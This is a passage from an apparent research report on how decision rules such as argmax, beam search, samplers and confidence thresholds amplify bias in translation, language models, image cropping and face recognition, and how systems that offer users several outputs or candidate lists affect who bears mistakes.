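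These figures measure total skew, so they can't show whether the model learned exaggerated probabilities or the decision step exaggerated accurate ones. Wang and Russakovsky's cutoff test came closer to separating the two because it left the probabilities unchanged. Wang and Russakovsky also found another fault in the original measure. MS-COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so an object can appear mostly with men without being specifically associated with them.

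Amplification is still hard to measure in newer systems that write captions. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) notes that scores on one established measure can be inconsistent because they depend on the software chosen to compare sentences. The 2017 numbers are therefore best read as early evidence that amplification exists, and they are a poor guide to how large it is today.

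### Gender in translation

In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues found that standard translation systems amplified gender stereotypes. For example, when translating into languages with gendered nouns, the systems made a doctor male even though the source text didn't state the doctor's gender. The researchers examined finished translations, so they too measured total skew.

One study, *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020), isolated the decision step by comparing translations produced by the same model with beam search and with words drawn at random according to their probabilities. In one test, random drawing produced "she" in 35% of the places where the human translation had it, and beam search in 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search often replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones and never did the reverse.

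Since the model was the same, beam search must have caused the difference. But the translator was weak, recovering "she" at most a third of the time, and the effect could be much smaller in a stronger system.

More recent audits include language models used as translators, and most again measure total skew. In the sentences that Zahraei and Emami used to measure bias, Google Translate chose "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%. On their test set, GPT-4 chose a gender-neutral pronoun in only 2.5% of such cases. An older translation model, mBART, did so in 93% after they trained it on their own examples. Training can therefore remove most of the masculine default, at least on sentences like those in the training examples. This doesn't show that the model's probabilities caused the whole default, because shifting them far enough also reverses the argmax choice.

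Of current translation research, the 2025 study by Staliūnaitė and colleagues comes closest to separating the causes. Its mechanic example suggests that some of the skew was already in the model's probabilities.

### Language models that repeat one answer

Some researchers use language models to simulate opinion surveys. They describe an imaginary person, ask the model to answer a question as that person would, and repeat this with many imaginary people. The method assumes that each reply is a random draw from sensible probabilities, so that the distribution of replies roughly matches that of a real survey.

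*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by putting each of 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans to 100 simulated people. On average, 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. By the same measure, the vendor's race labels in North Carolina were off by 7.5%. Giving the simulated people the demographic traits of Pew's actual respondents didn't help.

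The simulated people were also far too consistent. The researchers took 100 combinations of a person and a question and ran each one 50 times. In 57% of them, the answer was the same every time.

GPT-4o was choosing its words at random at the standard temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less extreme, so the decision step did not cause the problem. In a simpler test, the researchers told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they examined the probabilities, they found that on some tasks the gap between the top two answers was more than 14 nats, a logarithmic unit, which means odds of over a million to one. Turning those odds into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's highest setting is 2.

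Always picking the most probable answer (the argmax rule) and drawing an answer at random from the model's probabilities would have given practically the same results, because the model had put nearly all its probability on one answer. When the skew is split into two errors, almost all of it counts as error from the probabilities.

Much of the lost information was still in the model. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate, in a single reply, what percentage of Americans would choose each answer, its error fell from 46% to 22%. A product that asks such a model the same question ten times may show people ten copies of one answer. Asking the model to list the answers with their likely shares can work much better, but nobody can tell how accurate the list is without a survey to check it against.

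### What training does to the spread

Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it, usually in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards, often for answers that a program can check.

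Jang and colleagues traced much of the narrowing to these stages. They gave models target percentages and measured how far the percentages in 200 answers were from those targets. In three families of open models, the average distance, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.19 or 0.20 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 after post-training. More training on ordinary text and code did not cause a similar increase. The researchers also added varying amounts of the changes from instruction training to a base model, and the distance grew with the amount. This is strong evidence that instruction training increases the distance, though the base models also did poorly at the task, and all of them failed two of the five targets.

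Two studies examined OLMo 3 at different stages of training. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the meaning varied across 16 replies to the same prompt. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without giving the worker's gender, and compared the results with US labor statistics. The table shows both studies' results beside those of Jang and colleagues for the earlier OLMo 2.

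| Stage | OLMo 2: distance from target percentages | OLMo 3 Instruct: variety left | OLMo 3: odds that the worker is a woman, relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 | 62% | 2.3 |
| Preference training | 0.41 | 39% | 2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.44 | 34% | 3.1 |

Karouzos and colleagues kept the decoding settings the same throughout, so the loss of variety comes from training. The size of the loss depends on the training examples. A second version of OLMo 3, trained to reason step by step on the output of just two other models, lost 62% of its variety in supervised fine-tuning alone. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average, but were much less accurate.

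The researchers measured the loss of variety against the base model, not a human population. Losing variety isn't always bad, because some of it disappears when the model stops giving wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. The loss can also do harm on questions built around common misconceptions. On these questions, choosing the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking its single best guess, because the answers had converged on the misconception.

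Gadhia and colleagues compare their model with a real population and find a pattern contrary to the masculine default in translation. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, OLMo 3 made workers women more often than expected from labor statistics. The base model already had this tendency, and every stage of post-training strengthened it. An odds ratio of 3.1 would raise an even chance of a female character to about 76%. Occupational stereotypes remained, though, with carpenters still the least likely to be women.

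The fine-tuning examples don't obviously explain the shift. They contained only 7.7% more feminine words than masculine ones, and where they mentioned the 15 occupations, the workers were mostly men. Higher decoding temperatures also made female characters less likely. The study measures total skew at each stage, so it can show when the skew grew but not exactly how. The researchers compared their results with the labor statistics but did not argue that fiction should match them.

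*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models playing a character give kinder and more socially acceptable answers than the character should. Changing the temperature did not change this bias, so it also seems to lie in the learned probabilities.

### Where the decision step does cause the skew

Diffusion language models show the opposite pattern. Ordinary language models write one word after another, but a diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds. In each round it proposes a word for every blank, and a procedure called a sampler decides which proposals to keep. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied the sampler that comes with LLaDA, a widely used open diffusion model. When they asked for stories about a manager, the model gave a female main character a 66% probability, but only 21%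 of the finished stories had one.

To check that they were reading the model's probabilities correctly, the researchers generated 120 stories for each of 60 occupations with a slow method that follows the probabilities exactly. The results agreed closely with their reading, which supports the 66% figure.

Part of the skew arises because the sampler keeps the most probable proposals. Suppose a blank has a 60% chance of "he" and a 40% chance of "she". The model will propose "she" 40% of the time, but the sampler is more likely to reject "she" than "he" and leave the blank for a later round, when the model may propose "he". In LLaDA, this multiplied the odds of the more likely word by about 2.3, enough to reduce a 40% chance of "she" to 22%.

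That effect alone would have produced more female managers, not fewer, since the model already favored women. The order in which the sampler fills in blanks has the opposite effect. It starts with the blanks it is most confident about, and the words it puts there tend to suit a male character, so the surrounding text favors "he" by the time it chooses the pronoun. The skew toward men grew when the sampler filled in more blanks at once to save time. In stories where the model had no clear preference, 55% of the main characters were men when it filled one blank per round, and 80% when it filled four.

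Che and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, an ordinary model that writes from left to right. When they always took the most probable next word instead of drawing at random, the share of female characters rose only from 78.6% to 81.7%. The effect of the decision step thus varies greatly with the type of model, so an auditor can't assume that it is large or small.

The decision step also has a clear effect in what *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) calls decision models, which are language models that give a probability for each option on a fixed list so that other software can act on the top one. Companies offer them for sorting and routing requests. Havinga tested six, comparing each answer's average probability with how often it ranked first. One test asked who had written a child's phrase that gave no hint of gender. Counting only "girl" and "boy" answers, a Cloudflare model gave "girl"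 an average probability of 59%, but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers. The test used only eight phrases, in many wordings, so the exact figures could change with other phrases.

The gap was narrower in a more realistic test, where the models made yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans, transplants and visas. Changing a man to a woman in the description moved the average probability of a favorable answer by at most 1.5 percentage points and reversed between 34 and 110 of 3,150 decisions. The model was confident of both answers in only one of the reversed pairs. The argmax rule can turn a slight preference into a different decision only when the probabilities are close, and in most of the test's cases they weren't. Havinga had no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so the audit measures the models' preferences and what the decision step adds to them, but not the accuracy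 of the decisions.

The makers of these models advise customers to act only on confident answers, which is a threshold rule. Havinga tested this rule on questions about two people where the text didn't say which one was the answer. It removed many unfounded answers but kept the stereotyped ones more often than the others. For IBM's model, the stereotyped share rose from 76% to 85% of the answers that named someone. For Perplexity's, it rose from 81% to 100%, though only 16 answers were left. For Liquid AI's, it fell slightly. Dong and colleagues had also found that keeping only labels with a probability of at least 80% worsened the undercount of Black voters in the voter file.

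Letting the models answer "can't tell" worked better. When Havinga added that option for the children's phrases, four of the six models chose it every time, including the Cloudflare model that had often answered "girl".

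## Systems in use that show several outputs or return the choice to the user

Adding a "can't tell" option still leaves the decision to the model. Some companies have instead shown people more than one output or stopped making the choice automatically. Twitter changed how it displayed photographs in 2021, and Google, Apple and Microsoft have added choices to their translators. Face recognition software gives police and passport offices a longer list of similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them is the right person.

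### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018, Twitter began cropping the photographs in its timeline with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first. Cropping kept the photographs a consistent size, so users could see more posts at a glance. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the developers trained the model on eye-tracking data. The model scored every region of a photograph, and the software applied the argmax rule by centering the crop on the highest-scoring point.

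In fall 2020, users complained that Twitter's automatic image crops favored light-skinned people over dark-skinned people and sometimes showed women's bodies instead of their heads. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that its own tests had not shown racial or gender bias. For each pair of groups, it had made 200 images, each combining a face from each group, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. A test of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it could easily miss a modest preference.

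Twitter's researchers then ran a much larger test, in the study that introduced the term "argmax bias". They sorted photographs of celebrities from Wikidata into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six pairings of these groups, they drew 10,000 random pairs of photographs, joined each pair side by side and recorded which photograph contained the highest-scoring point. Without bias, each group's photographs would contain that point half the time.

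The model favored women over men by 8 percentage points above an even split, and white people over Black people by 4 points. (The supplement by Dong and colleagues mistakenly reverses the gender result.) The preference for white people was 7 points among women and 2 points among men. The model chose white women over Black men in 63.5% of pairs.

The researchers gave a margin of error of about one point, but it accounts only for chance in how the photographs were paired. They had just 213 photographs of white women and used them repeatedly, so the figures are less certain for other photographs. The layout also affected the results. When the researchers scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. The preference for women over men remained. The researchers suggested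 that contrast might be one reason, since many of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out.

An independent audit of the same software found much larger differences. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane copied the format of a viral test image, a tall strip with Barack Obama's face at one end, Mitch McConnell's at the other and white space between them. They replaced the politicians with standardized portraits of volunteers and made 500 images for each pair of groups. When the pair was a white woman and a Black man, Twitter's software kept only the woman in 448 of the 500 images, or 90%. Apple's cropping tool kept the man in 389. Google's kept the man in 299, the woman in 99 and the blank middle in 102.

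Prabhu and colleagues warn against relying on any of these numbers. Changing the image's shape, lighting or background color could greatly change the results, and they worry that a company could pick whichever format made its software look fair. Twitter's software favored white women over Black men in both studies, but how much depended heavily on how the researchers built the images.

The two studies also got different results for crops of women's bodies. Twitter's researchers checked 100 photographs of each gender and found that about three in 100 crops missed the head. Prabhu and colleagues chose 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, in front of walls of logos, and judged that 138 of Twitter's crops (41%) focused on the body in the way users had complained about. The highest-scoring point was often a logo or a piece of jewelry or clothing near the woman's chest or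 waist. Apple's tool never cropped the same photographs this way, and Google's came close in only three. Both results can be right, because the fault was rare in general but common in one kind of picture. Anyone posting a red-carpet photograph would notice the fault at once if they saw the crop first, even though a test on average photographs would miss it.

Neither study isolated the effect of always choosing the top point. Twitter's researchers argued for this effect from one example, a group photograph of AI researchers in which several points had nearly equal scores. Moving from the highest-scoring point to the second highest shifted the crop from the bottom of the picture to the top, so a tiny difference in score can decide who appears in the preview. Measuring the effect across many pictures would require comparing how often each group won with its share of the total score. The researchers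 didn't report this comparison, so the 63.5% may come largely from the scores themselves. Calibration can't help either, because there is no correct crop to check the scores against.

The researchers listed several alternatives and their drawbacks:

| Approach | Who chooses | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the center at random, in proportion to the scores | Software | Less systematic skew, no work for users | The same photograph can get different crops |
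| Average the scores | Software | Less systematic skew, no work for users | With one person on each side, the crop can show the gap between them |
| Offer the *k* highest-scoring points | User | Less work than cropping by hand | More work as *k* grows, and all *k* points may be unsuitable |
| Let the user mark any point | User | Full control | A nuisance for people who don't care about the crop |
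| Show the whole picture with padding | Nobody | Nothing is lost | Very long or wide pictures become too small to read |

Offering the *k* highest-scoring points comes closest to Narayanan's proposal that users choose among a model's possible outputs. But the three highest points could all be on one person's face, and the menu would then offer three versions of the same crop. The researchers therefore wanted a rule to keep the points from clustering, and user studies to find the right value of *k*. They also suggested a hybrid that would crop automatically and ask for confirmation only when the top points are far apart.

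Twitter chose to show photographs of standard proportions in full rather than adopt any of these menus. It began testing the change in its phone app in March 2021 and had released it to everyone by May. It also added an accurate preview, so people could see how a photograph would look before they posted it. The company concluded that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people", though for most photographs its change removed the need to decide. This is a good outcome, since showing the whole photograph requires no work from the user and can't favor anyone. Twitter mentioned positive feedback but published no figures on it.

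### Two translations in Google Translate

An English sentence about one doctor usually needs a gendered pronoun, so a translator can rarely avoid choosing one. In 2018 Google began showing both feminine and masculine versions for single words translated from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English. The single words only needed a dictionary with gender labels. Johnson describes a three-step process for the Turkish sentences.

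Google first had to detect whether a query left gender open. Turkish often omits the pronoun, so checking queries against a list of pronouns wasn't enough. For example, "Biliyor mu?" contains no pronoun but can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google therefore trained a classifier on thousands of Turkish examples that people had rated as gender-neutral or not.

If the classifier classified the query as gender-neutral, the system used the translation model to produce a feminine version, a masculine version and a version with no gender specified. Google had trained the model by sorting example translations by gender and adding a marker for the desired gender to the start of each sentence. Given "o bir doktor" and the feminine marker, the model produced "She is a doctor". It produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

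The last step compared the two versions, and if they differed in anything except gender, even in using "really" rather than "actually", the user saw only the default translation. Because this check was so strict, the system showed both versions for only about 60% of the queries that qualified. Roughly 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous, so out of 1,000, about 100 would need two translations and about 60 would get them. The other 40 would get only the default translation, with no sign that there was an alternative.

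Google replaced this process two years later. Johnson (2020) explains in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* that the two versions often failed the final check because the model had written them independently, and that every new source language needed its own classifier. The new system first translates the query as usual. If the result specifies a gender that the source doesn't, a second model rewrites the sentence with the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else has changed. Because the rewriter starts from the finished translation, it is unlikely to swap "really" for "actually".

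To train the rewriter, Google used a program to swap the pronouns in ordinary English sentences. When a swap had more than one possible result, a language model chose the most natural version. For example, "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "I saw her car". The rewriter needed only English sentences, so Google could use it for any gender-neutral source language. Google extended the feature to translations from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English, and also from English into Spanish, the most popular language pair on the service.

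Google counted a translation as biased if it chose a gender that the source left open. Its measure of success, "bias reduction", was how much less often the new system did this than a system that gives only one translation. The reduction was at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, and rose from 60% to 95% for Turkish. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

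The rewriter also avoids a weakness of menus made from a model's top outputs, because it produces the feminine version when asked, however low a probability the translation model gave it. Users therefore see the same screen whether the model is 55% or 99% sure of "he". However, Google had to decide in advance that gender was the difference worth showing and build a tool specifically for it. The tool doesn't help with sentences that are ambiguous in other ways, and it offers no version for people who are neither men nor women.

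Google still offers the feature. According to its help page, the feature works for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, but the page doesn't list the languages. The two versions appear in alphabetical order by label, so the feminine version comes first in English and the order doesn't reflect the model's preference. Users who save a translation can't save one version without the other.

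Sheets (2026), a Google product manager, announced a broader version of this idea in February. The Translate app would offer alternative phrasings, with tips on when to use each. Someone translating "It's raining cats and dogs" can compare several expressions and ask follow-up questions about their situation. The feature launched first in the United States and India. The announcement covered tone and idiom but not gender. The explanations could matter more than the extra phrasings, since someone who doesn't speak the language can't otherwise judge between them.

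### Choices for each person at Apple and Microsoft

Some sentences need more than two versions. "The doctor met the nurse" mentions two people without specifying their gender, so it has four possible Spanish translations. A sentence with *n* such people has 2ⁿ, or 16 for four people. A system that offers only an all-feminine and an all-masculine version leaves out every mixed combination, including the female doctor and male nurse that a translator following stereotypes is least likely to produce.

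Apple's researchers found a way to offer every combination of genders without listing each full translation. In *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024) wanted to let users resolve ambiguity in a "frictionless manner". Narayanan thought this frictionless quality stood in the way of user choice. According to Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity*, their model produces one translation with a feminine and a masculine form for each affected phrase, and links each phrase to the English word that controls its gender. In a sentence about a nurse and a doctor, for example, a user who makes the nurse a man changes every word that depends on the nurse, while the doctor stays the same.

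Apple used a detector and a rewriter to prepare the training examples, and the translation model learned to produce the alternatives itself. It needs neither tool while running, so the alternatives add no delay. Apple introduced the feature with iOS 17, for translations from English into Spanish, French and Portuguese.

Users of Apple's Translate app can tap a light-colored word to choose its feminine or masculine form, and can turn this feature off, according to the *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 26. If the gender isn't specified, the app starts with the gender-neutral form. Some words don't have one (the Spanish for "nurse" is either "enfermera" or "enfermero"), so some users must still start from a guess. The iOS 27 guide leaves out the instructions for choosing a gender, but this doesn't prove that Apple has removed the feature.

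Apple's design takes up less space than Google's and handles more combinations, but it is easier to overlook. Google shows two complete sentences under a message that the translations are gender-specific, while Apple shows one sentence with a pale word in it, so someone in a hurry could copy the default without realizing there was a choice.

Microsoft added feminine and masculine versions to its Bing translator in March 2023 for translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian. Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023) gives the example "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby." The word "her" shows that the lawyer is a woman but leaves the driver's gender open, so only the driver needs two versions. The system uses a model to work out which words refer to the same person, then builds several possible rewrites of the translation. Grammatical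 rules remove the faulty ones, and the translation model scores the rest to pick the best. This is a sensible use of the model's scores because they determine how the alternative is phrased but not whether the user sees it.

### Neutral wording and withheld suggestions

A translation system can also use gender-neutral wording. This suits a reader who doesn't know who the sentence is about, and it includes people whom neither feminine nor masculine wording fits. It is less useful to a reader who knows the person and wants a specific translation.

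Translation systems rarely use gender-neutral wording unprompted when the source text leaves gender ambiguous. In *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025) tested 21 systems that translated from English into Spanish, Czech or Icelandic, where adjectives usually change with gender. They compared pairs of nearly identical sentences. For example, "'You're stubborn,' I said to him" makes clear that the stubborn person is a man, while "'I'm stubborn,' I said to him" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender. A system that preserves ambiguity should use neutral wording more often when translating the second sentence.

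When the English left gender out, the share of neutral translations changed by no more than three percentage points in any system, and most systems used more masculine forms instead. The difficulty of the task probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers had chosen adjectives that usually have a neutral synonym, and a human translator wouldn't be expected to struggle with them.

The word "they" had more effect. When the English used it for one person, five systems switched to neutral wording more often, two of them in Icelandic and three in Czech, but none in Spanish. Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, changed the most, raising its share of neutral translations into Icelandic from 22% to 40%. It did this mostly by writing both endings of an adjective, as an English form might print "he/she". Dawkins and colleagues count this as a neutral strategy, though it shows the reader two outputs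 inside one sentence. Writing both endings still leaves out anyone whom neither ending fits.

These results suggest that the systems respond more to a visible signal of neutrality than to missing information. A sentence with "they" may get neutral wording, while an equally ambiguous sentence with "I" almost certainly won't.

Gmail avoids the problem by leaving gendered pronouns out of its suggestions. Its Smart Compose feature, introduced in May 2018, suggests words to finish a sentence as the user types. In a test before the launch, a Google researcher typed that they were going to meet an investor, and the software suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Product manager Paul Lambert said the team tried several fixes but none removed the problem entirely, according to Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 11282018* (2018). Google therefore blocked the pronouns, and Mashable confirmed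 with the company that the block was in place from the start.

After "I love", for example, Gmail may suggest "you" or "it", but never "him" or "her", according to a Reuters report carried by Global News. The writer has to type the pronoun, which takes a second, and almost always knows which one is right. Lambert said less than 1% of suggestions are affected.

Blocking gendered pronouns fully solves the problem in Gmail, and users lose little because the suggestions are optional. The block applies even when the email has already made the person's gender clear, so Gmail also loses some correct suggestions, but few users are likely to notice. A translator couldn't do the same, because a translation with a missing pronoun is incomplete.

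### Candidate lists in face recognition

Face recognition software has long returned lists of faces because a single match is often uncertain. An investigator submits a probe image, such as a frame from a surveillance camera. The software scores its similarity to every photograph in a database, which may hold mugshots, driver's license photos or passport photos. The investigator then sees the highest-scoring faces in order and decides whether any shows the same person.

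Passport offices use the same kind of search to find people applying for a second passport under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a test built from real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, commercial software listed eight similar faces from more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick the matching face or say that it wasn't there.

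In the first experiment, 36 students were correct on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The second experiment compared passport staff with untrained people and allowed 18 seconds per list:

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48% |
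| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

The reviewing officers chose the wrong face or missed the right one so often that answering "not there" every time would have scored slightly better, at 50%, though it would have caught no fraud. They checked about 60 lists a day at work, and years in the job made no difference to their accuracy. The examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong face less often, but they missed the right one as often as everyone else. Their 69% is a rough figure because there were only seven of them, and the study can't separate the effect of their training from natural ability.

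The size of the database explains part of the difficulty. In an earlier experiment with lists of ten faces chosen by people, the error rate was only 30%. Software that searches a million photographs fills the list with much closer lookalikes. White and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in their results. Participants did slightly better with faces that weren't white, the reverse of what such studies usually find. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to search and could find more convincing wrong answers.

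A longer search therefore helps the software but makes the person's task harder. In a benchmark on 1.6 million mugshots, the same software put the right person among its top eight in about 90% of cases. White and colleagues concluded that under conditions like theirs, the accuracy of the whole system, including the person choosing, would be about half that figure.

The test also probably produced better results than officers would achieve in practice, because half of its lists contained a match, whereas one estimate put fraud at one in 400 passport applications. At that rate, an officer who checks eight faces per application would look at about 3,200 faces to find one match. Other laboratory work suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

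A police investigator faces the opposite danger, because they are under pressure to find someone. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people surveillance images of two real suspects, each with three candidates who only resembled the suspect. Participants could answer "none of them", which was correct both times. In one task, 74% of participants named an innocent person, and in the other 57% did.

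The researchers had also randomly assigned extra information to the candidates. In the first task, each candidate had a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. People thought the candidate with 98 looked most like the suspect, with an average rating of 4.2 out of 7 against 3.2 for the candidate with 84. But the scores didn't change whom they accused, and each candidate got about a third of the accusations. In the second task, one candidate supposedly had a record of similar crimes, one had already been in prison when the crime took place and so could not have been there, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The candidate with the criminal record received 51% of the accusations, and the one who had been in prison received 26%.

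Some participants may not have read closely, since only 21 of the 149 passed an attention check at the end. None of the participants was a professional examiner. The first task used white faces and the second used Black faces, so the study also can't show whether a life story influences people more than a number does. On the other hand, the candidates didn't look much like the suspects. A real search of a large database would find closer lookalikes, often dozens of them.

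The order of a list can also mislead professionals. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment with fingerprint examiners, who use similar ranked lists. When researchers shuffled the order, examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

Stewart and Kukucka note that facial recognition has contributed to wrongful arrests, and their experiment suggests one way this can happen. The software ranks the faces in its database, so one is always the most similar, even if the offender's face was never there. A long list doesn't help in that case and may make a false match more likely by adding lookalikes. A translation tool that shows both "he" and "she" can also fail some people, but one of the two is right for most sentences.

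Police lineups have a safeguard that these lists lack. A lineup places one suspect among people the police know are innocent, so a witness who picks one of the others has clearly made a mistake. Everyone on a candidate list is a possible suspect, so a wrong choice looks the same as a right one. Stewart and Kukucka mention a proposal to add faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. They recommend hiding the scores and personal details, shuffling the order, reminding investigators that the offender may be absent, and having a second person check the match without knowing the first person's answer.

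Training is also lacking. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report finding that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven federal agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches. More practice alone is unlikely to help, because investigators improve only if they learn which of their matches were wrong.

### Who chooses and who bears a mistake

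All of these systems return a choice to a person, but only some of those people can make it well.

| System | Who chooses | What that person knows | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's photo preview | The person posting | What they want the photograph to show | The person posting and anyone else in the picture |
| Two translations | The person translating | Often whom the sentence is about | The user, their readers and the person described |
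| Gmail without gendered pronouns | The writer | Almost always the right pronoun | The writer and the person described |
| Passport check | A passport officer | Only what the photographs show | An innocent applicant, or the public if fraud succeeds |
| Police search | An investigator | The photographs and perhaps details of the case | The person wrongly accused |

User choice works best in Gmail, where the writer has information that the software lacks and would be embarrassed by a mistake. Someone translating a message about their own doctor is in a similar position. Someone reading a Turkish news story about a stranger isn't, but they can still learn from two translations that the Turkish doesn't specify a gender, which a single translation would hide.

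A list of candidate faces helps an investigator much less, because the investigator doesn't know the offender's face any better than the software does. A wrong choice can also send someone else to jail. The list can make this worse if people treat the investigator's choice as confirmation of the software's result, even though both rely on the same blurry picture. Independent evidence, such as a phone record that places the suspect elsewhere, would provide information that neither the software nor a second look at the photographs can.

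Wrong defaults also affect users unequally. If a translator makes everyone masculine, a man translating a text about himself can usually leave it alone, but a woman has to correct it. *What the Harm?* (2024) isolated this extra work by having people edit the same translations twice, once to refer to a woman and once to refer to a man. Dawkins and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that women have more correcting to do. Showing a feminine version reduces that work to a single choice, which helps even if most users never need it.

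The companies' accounts don't include how often people use these choices. Google reported how reliably it produced two translations, but not how many users copied each one. Apple described how to change a word's gender, but didn't give the share of users who do it. People tend to keep a default, so a choice that takes an extra tap could leave most of the skew in place. Showing both options equally could also create a new skew. For example, if everyone in a hurry copied the first of Google's two English translations, their texts would refer to every doctor as a woman.

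To test whether offering a second translation makes users' texts more accurate, a company could randomly show some users one translation and others two. It could then ask users whom they meant and compare their answers with the texts they sent. Counting clicks would not be enough, because a user who picks "he" may well be writing about a man. Google, Apple and Microsoft did not report such a trial when describing these features.

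## Experiments with people who choose from a model's list of likely answers

Controlled experiments can measure whether seeing several answers makes people more accurate. Researchers give people a task with a known right answer, such as naming the object in a photograph, and show some of them a model's list of likely answers. This list is called a prediction set, and coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer.

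### Building the list

The simplest method, top-k, always shows the k most probable answers, for example the top three. The designer picks k and checks on test data how often the list contains the right answer. Every list has the same length, so the length doesn't show how uncertain the model is.

Conformal prediction instead varies the length of the lists to reach a coverage the designer picks. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). It works with any model that scores possible answers, but it needs some cases with known answers that the developers kept out of training. Suppose a model names the animal in a photograph, the designer has nine held-out photographs, and the target is 80% coverage.

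1. For each held-out photograph, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right animal from one. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little probability. Suppose the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
2. Multiply the number of photographs plus one by the target coverage, and round up if necessary. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth smallest score, 0.70, becomes the threshold.
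3. For a new photograph, list every animal with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives a new photograph 85% for "wolf", 10% for "dog" and 5% for "fox", the list contains only "wolf". At 45%, 35% and 20%, it contains "wolf" and "dog". If four animals have 25% each, the list is empty, and the designer needs a fallback, such as letting the person choose freely. In symbols,

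C(x) = all answers y for which 1 − q(y, x) ≤ t

where t is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the n held-out scores, and α is the share of misses that the designer accepts.

The coverage comes from ranking the scores. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine held-out ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. In that case it is no higher than the eighth smallest held-out score, and the right answer is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, although a poor model's lists must be longer to reach the same coverage.

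The 80% is an average over all photographs, so the list for a particular photograph may be more or less likely to contain the right answer. Suppose two thirds of the photographs are clear, and their lists contain the right answer 95% of the time. If the lists for the blurred third contain it only 50% of the time, the average is still 80%. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that some applied papers wrongly describe these lists as personalized measures of uncertainty. Earlier researchers proved that no method can guarantee coverage for each case without assumptions about the data.

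The same average can be high even when the lists leave out rare answers. If common plants make up 90% of the photographs sent to an identification app, lists that always include the right common plant but never a rare one have 90% coverage. A list meant to correct the skew against rare answers could therefore have the same skew. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) address this problem in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* because many threatened species are rare in the data. Giving each species its own threshold gets the rare ones onto the lists but makes the lists extremely long.

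As a compromise, Ding and colleagues divide each species' probability by its share of all photographs. Suppose the model gives 60% to a plant that makes up 6% of photographs, and 2% to one that makes up 0.1%. The ratios are 10 and 20, so the rarer plant ranks higher. The researchers prove that, with accurate probabilities, this ranking gives the best average coverage across species for a given list length. They simulated the people choosing from the lists, so their tests don't measure how real users would handle the extra names.

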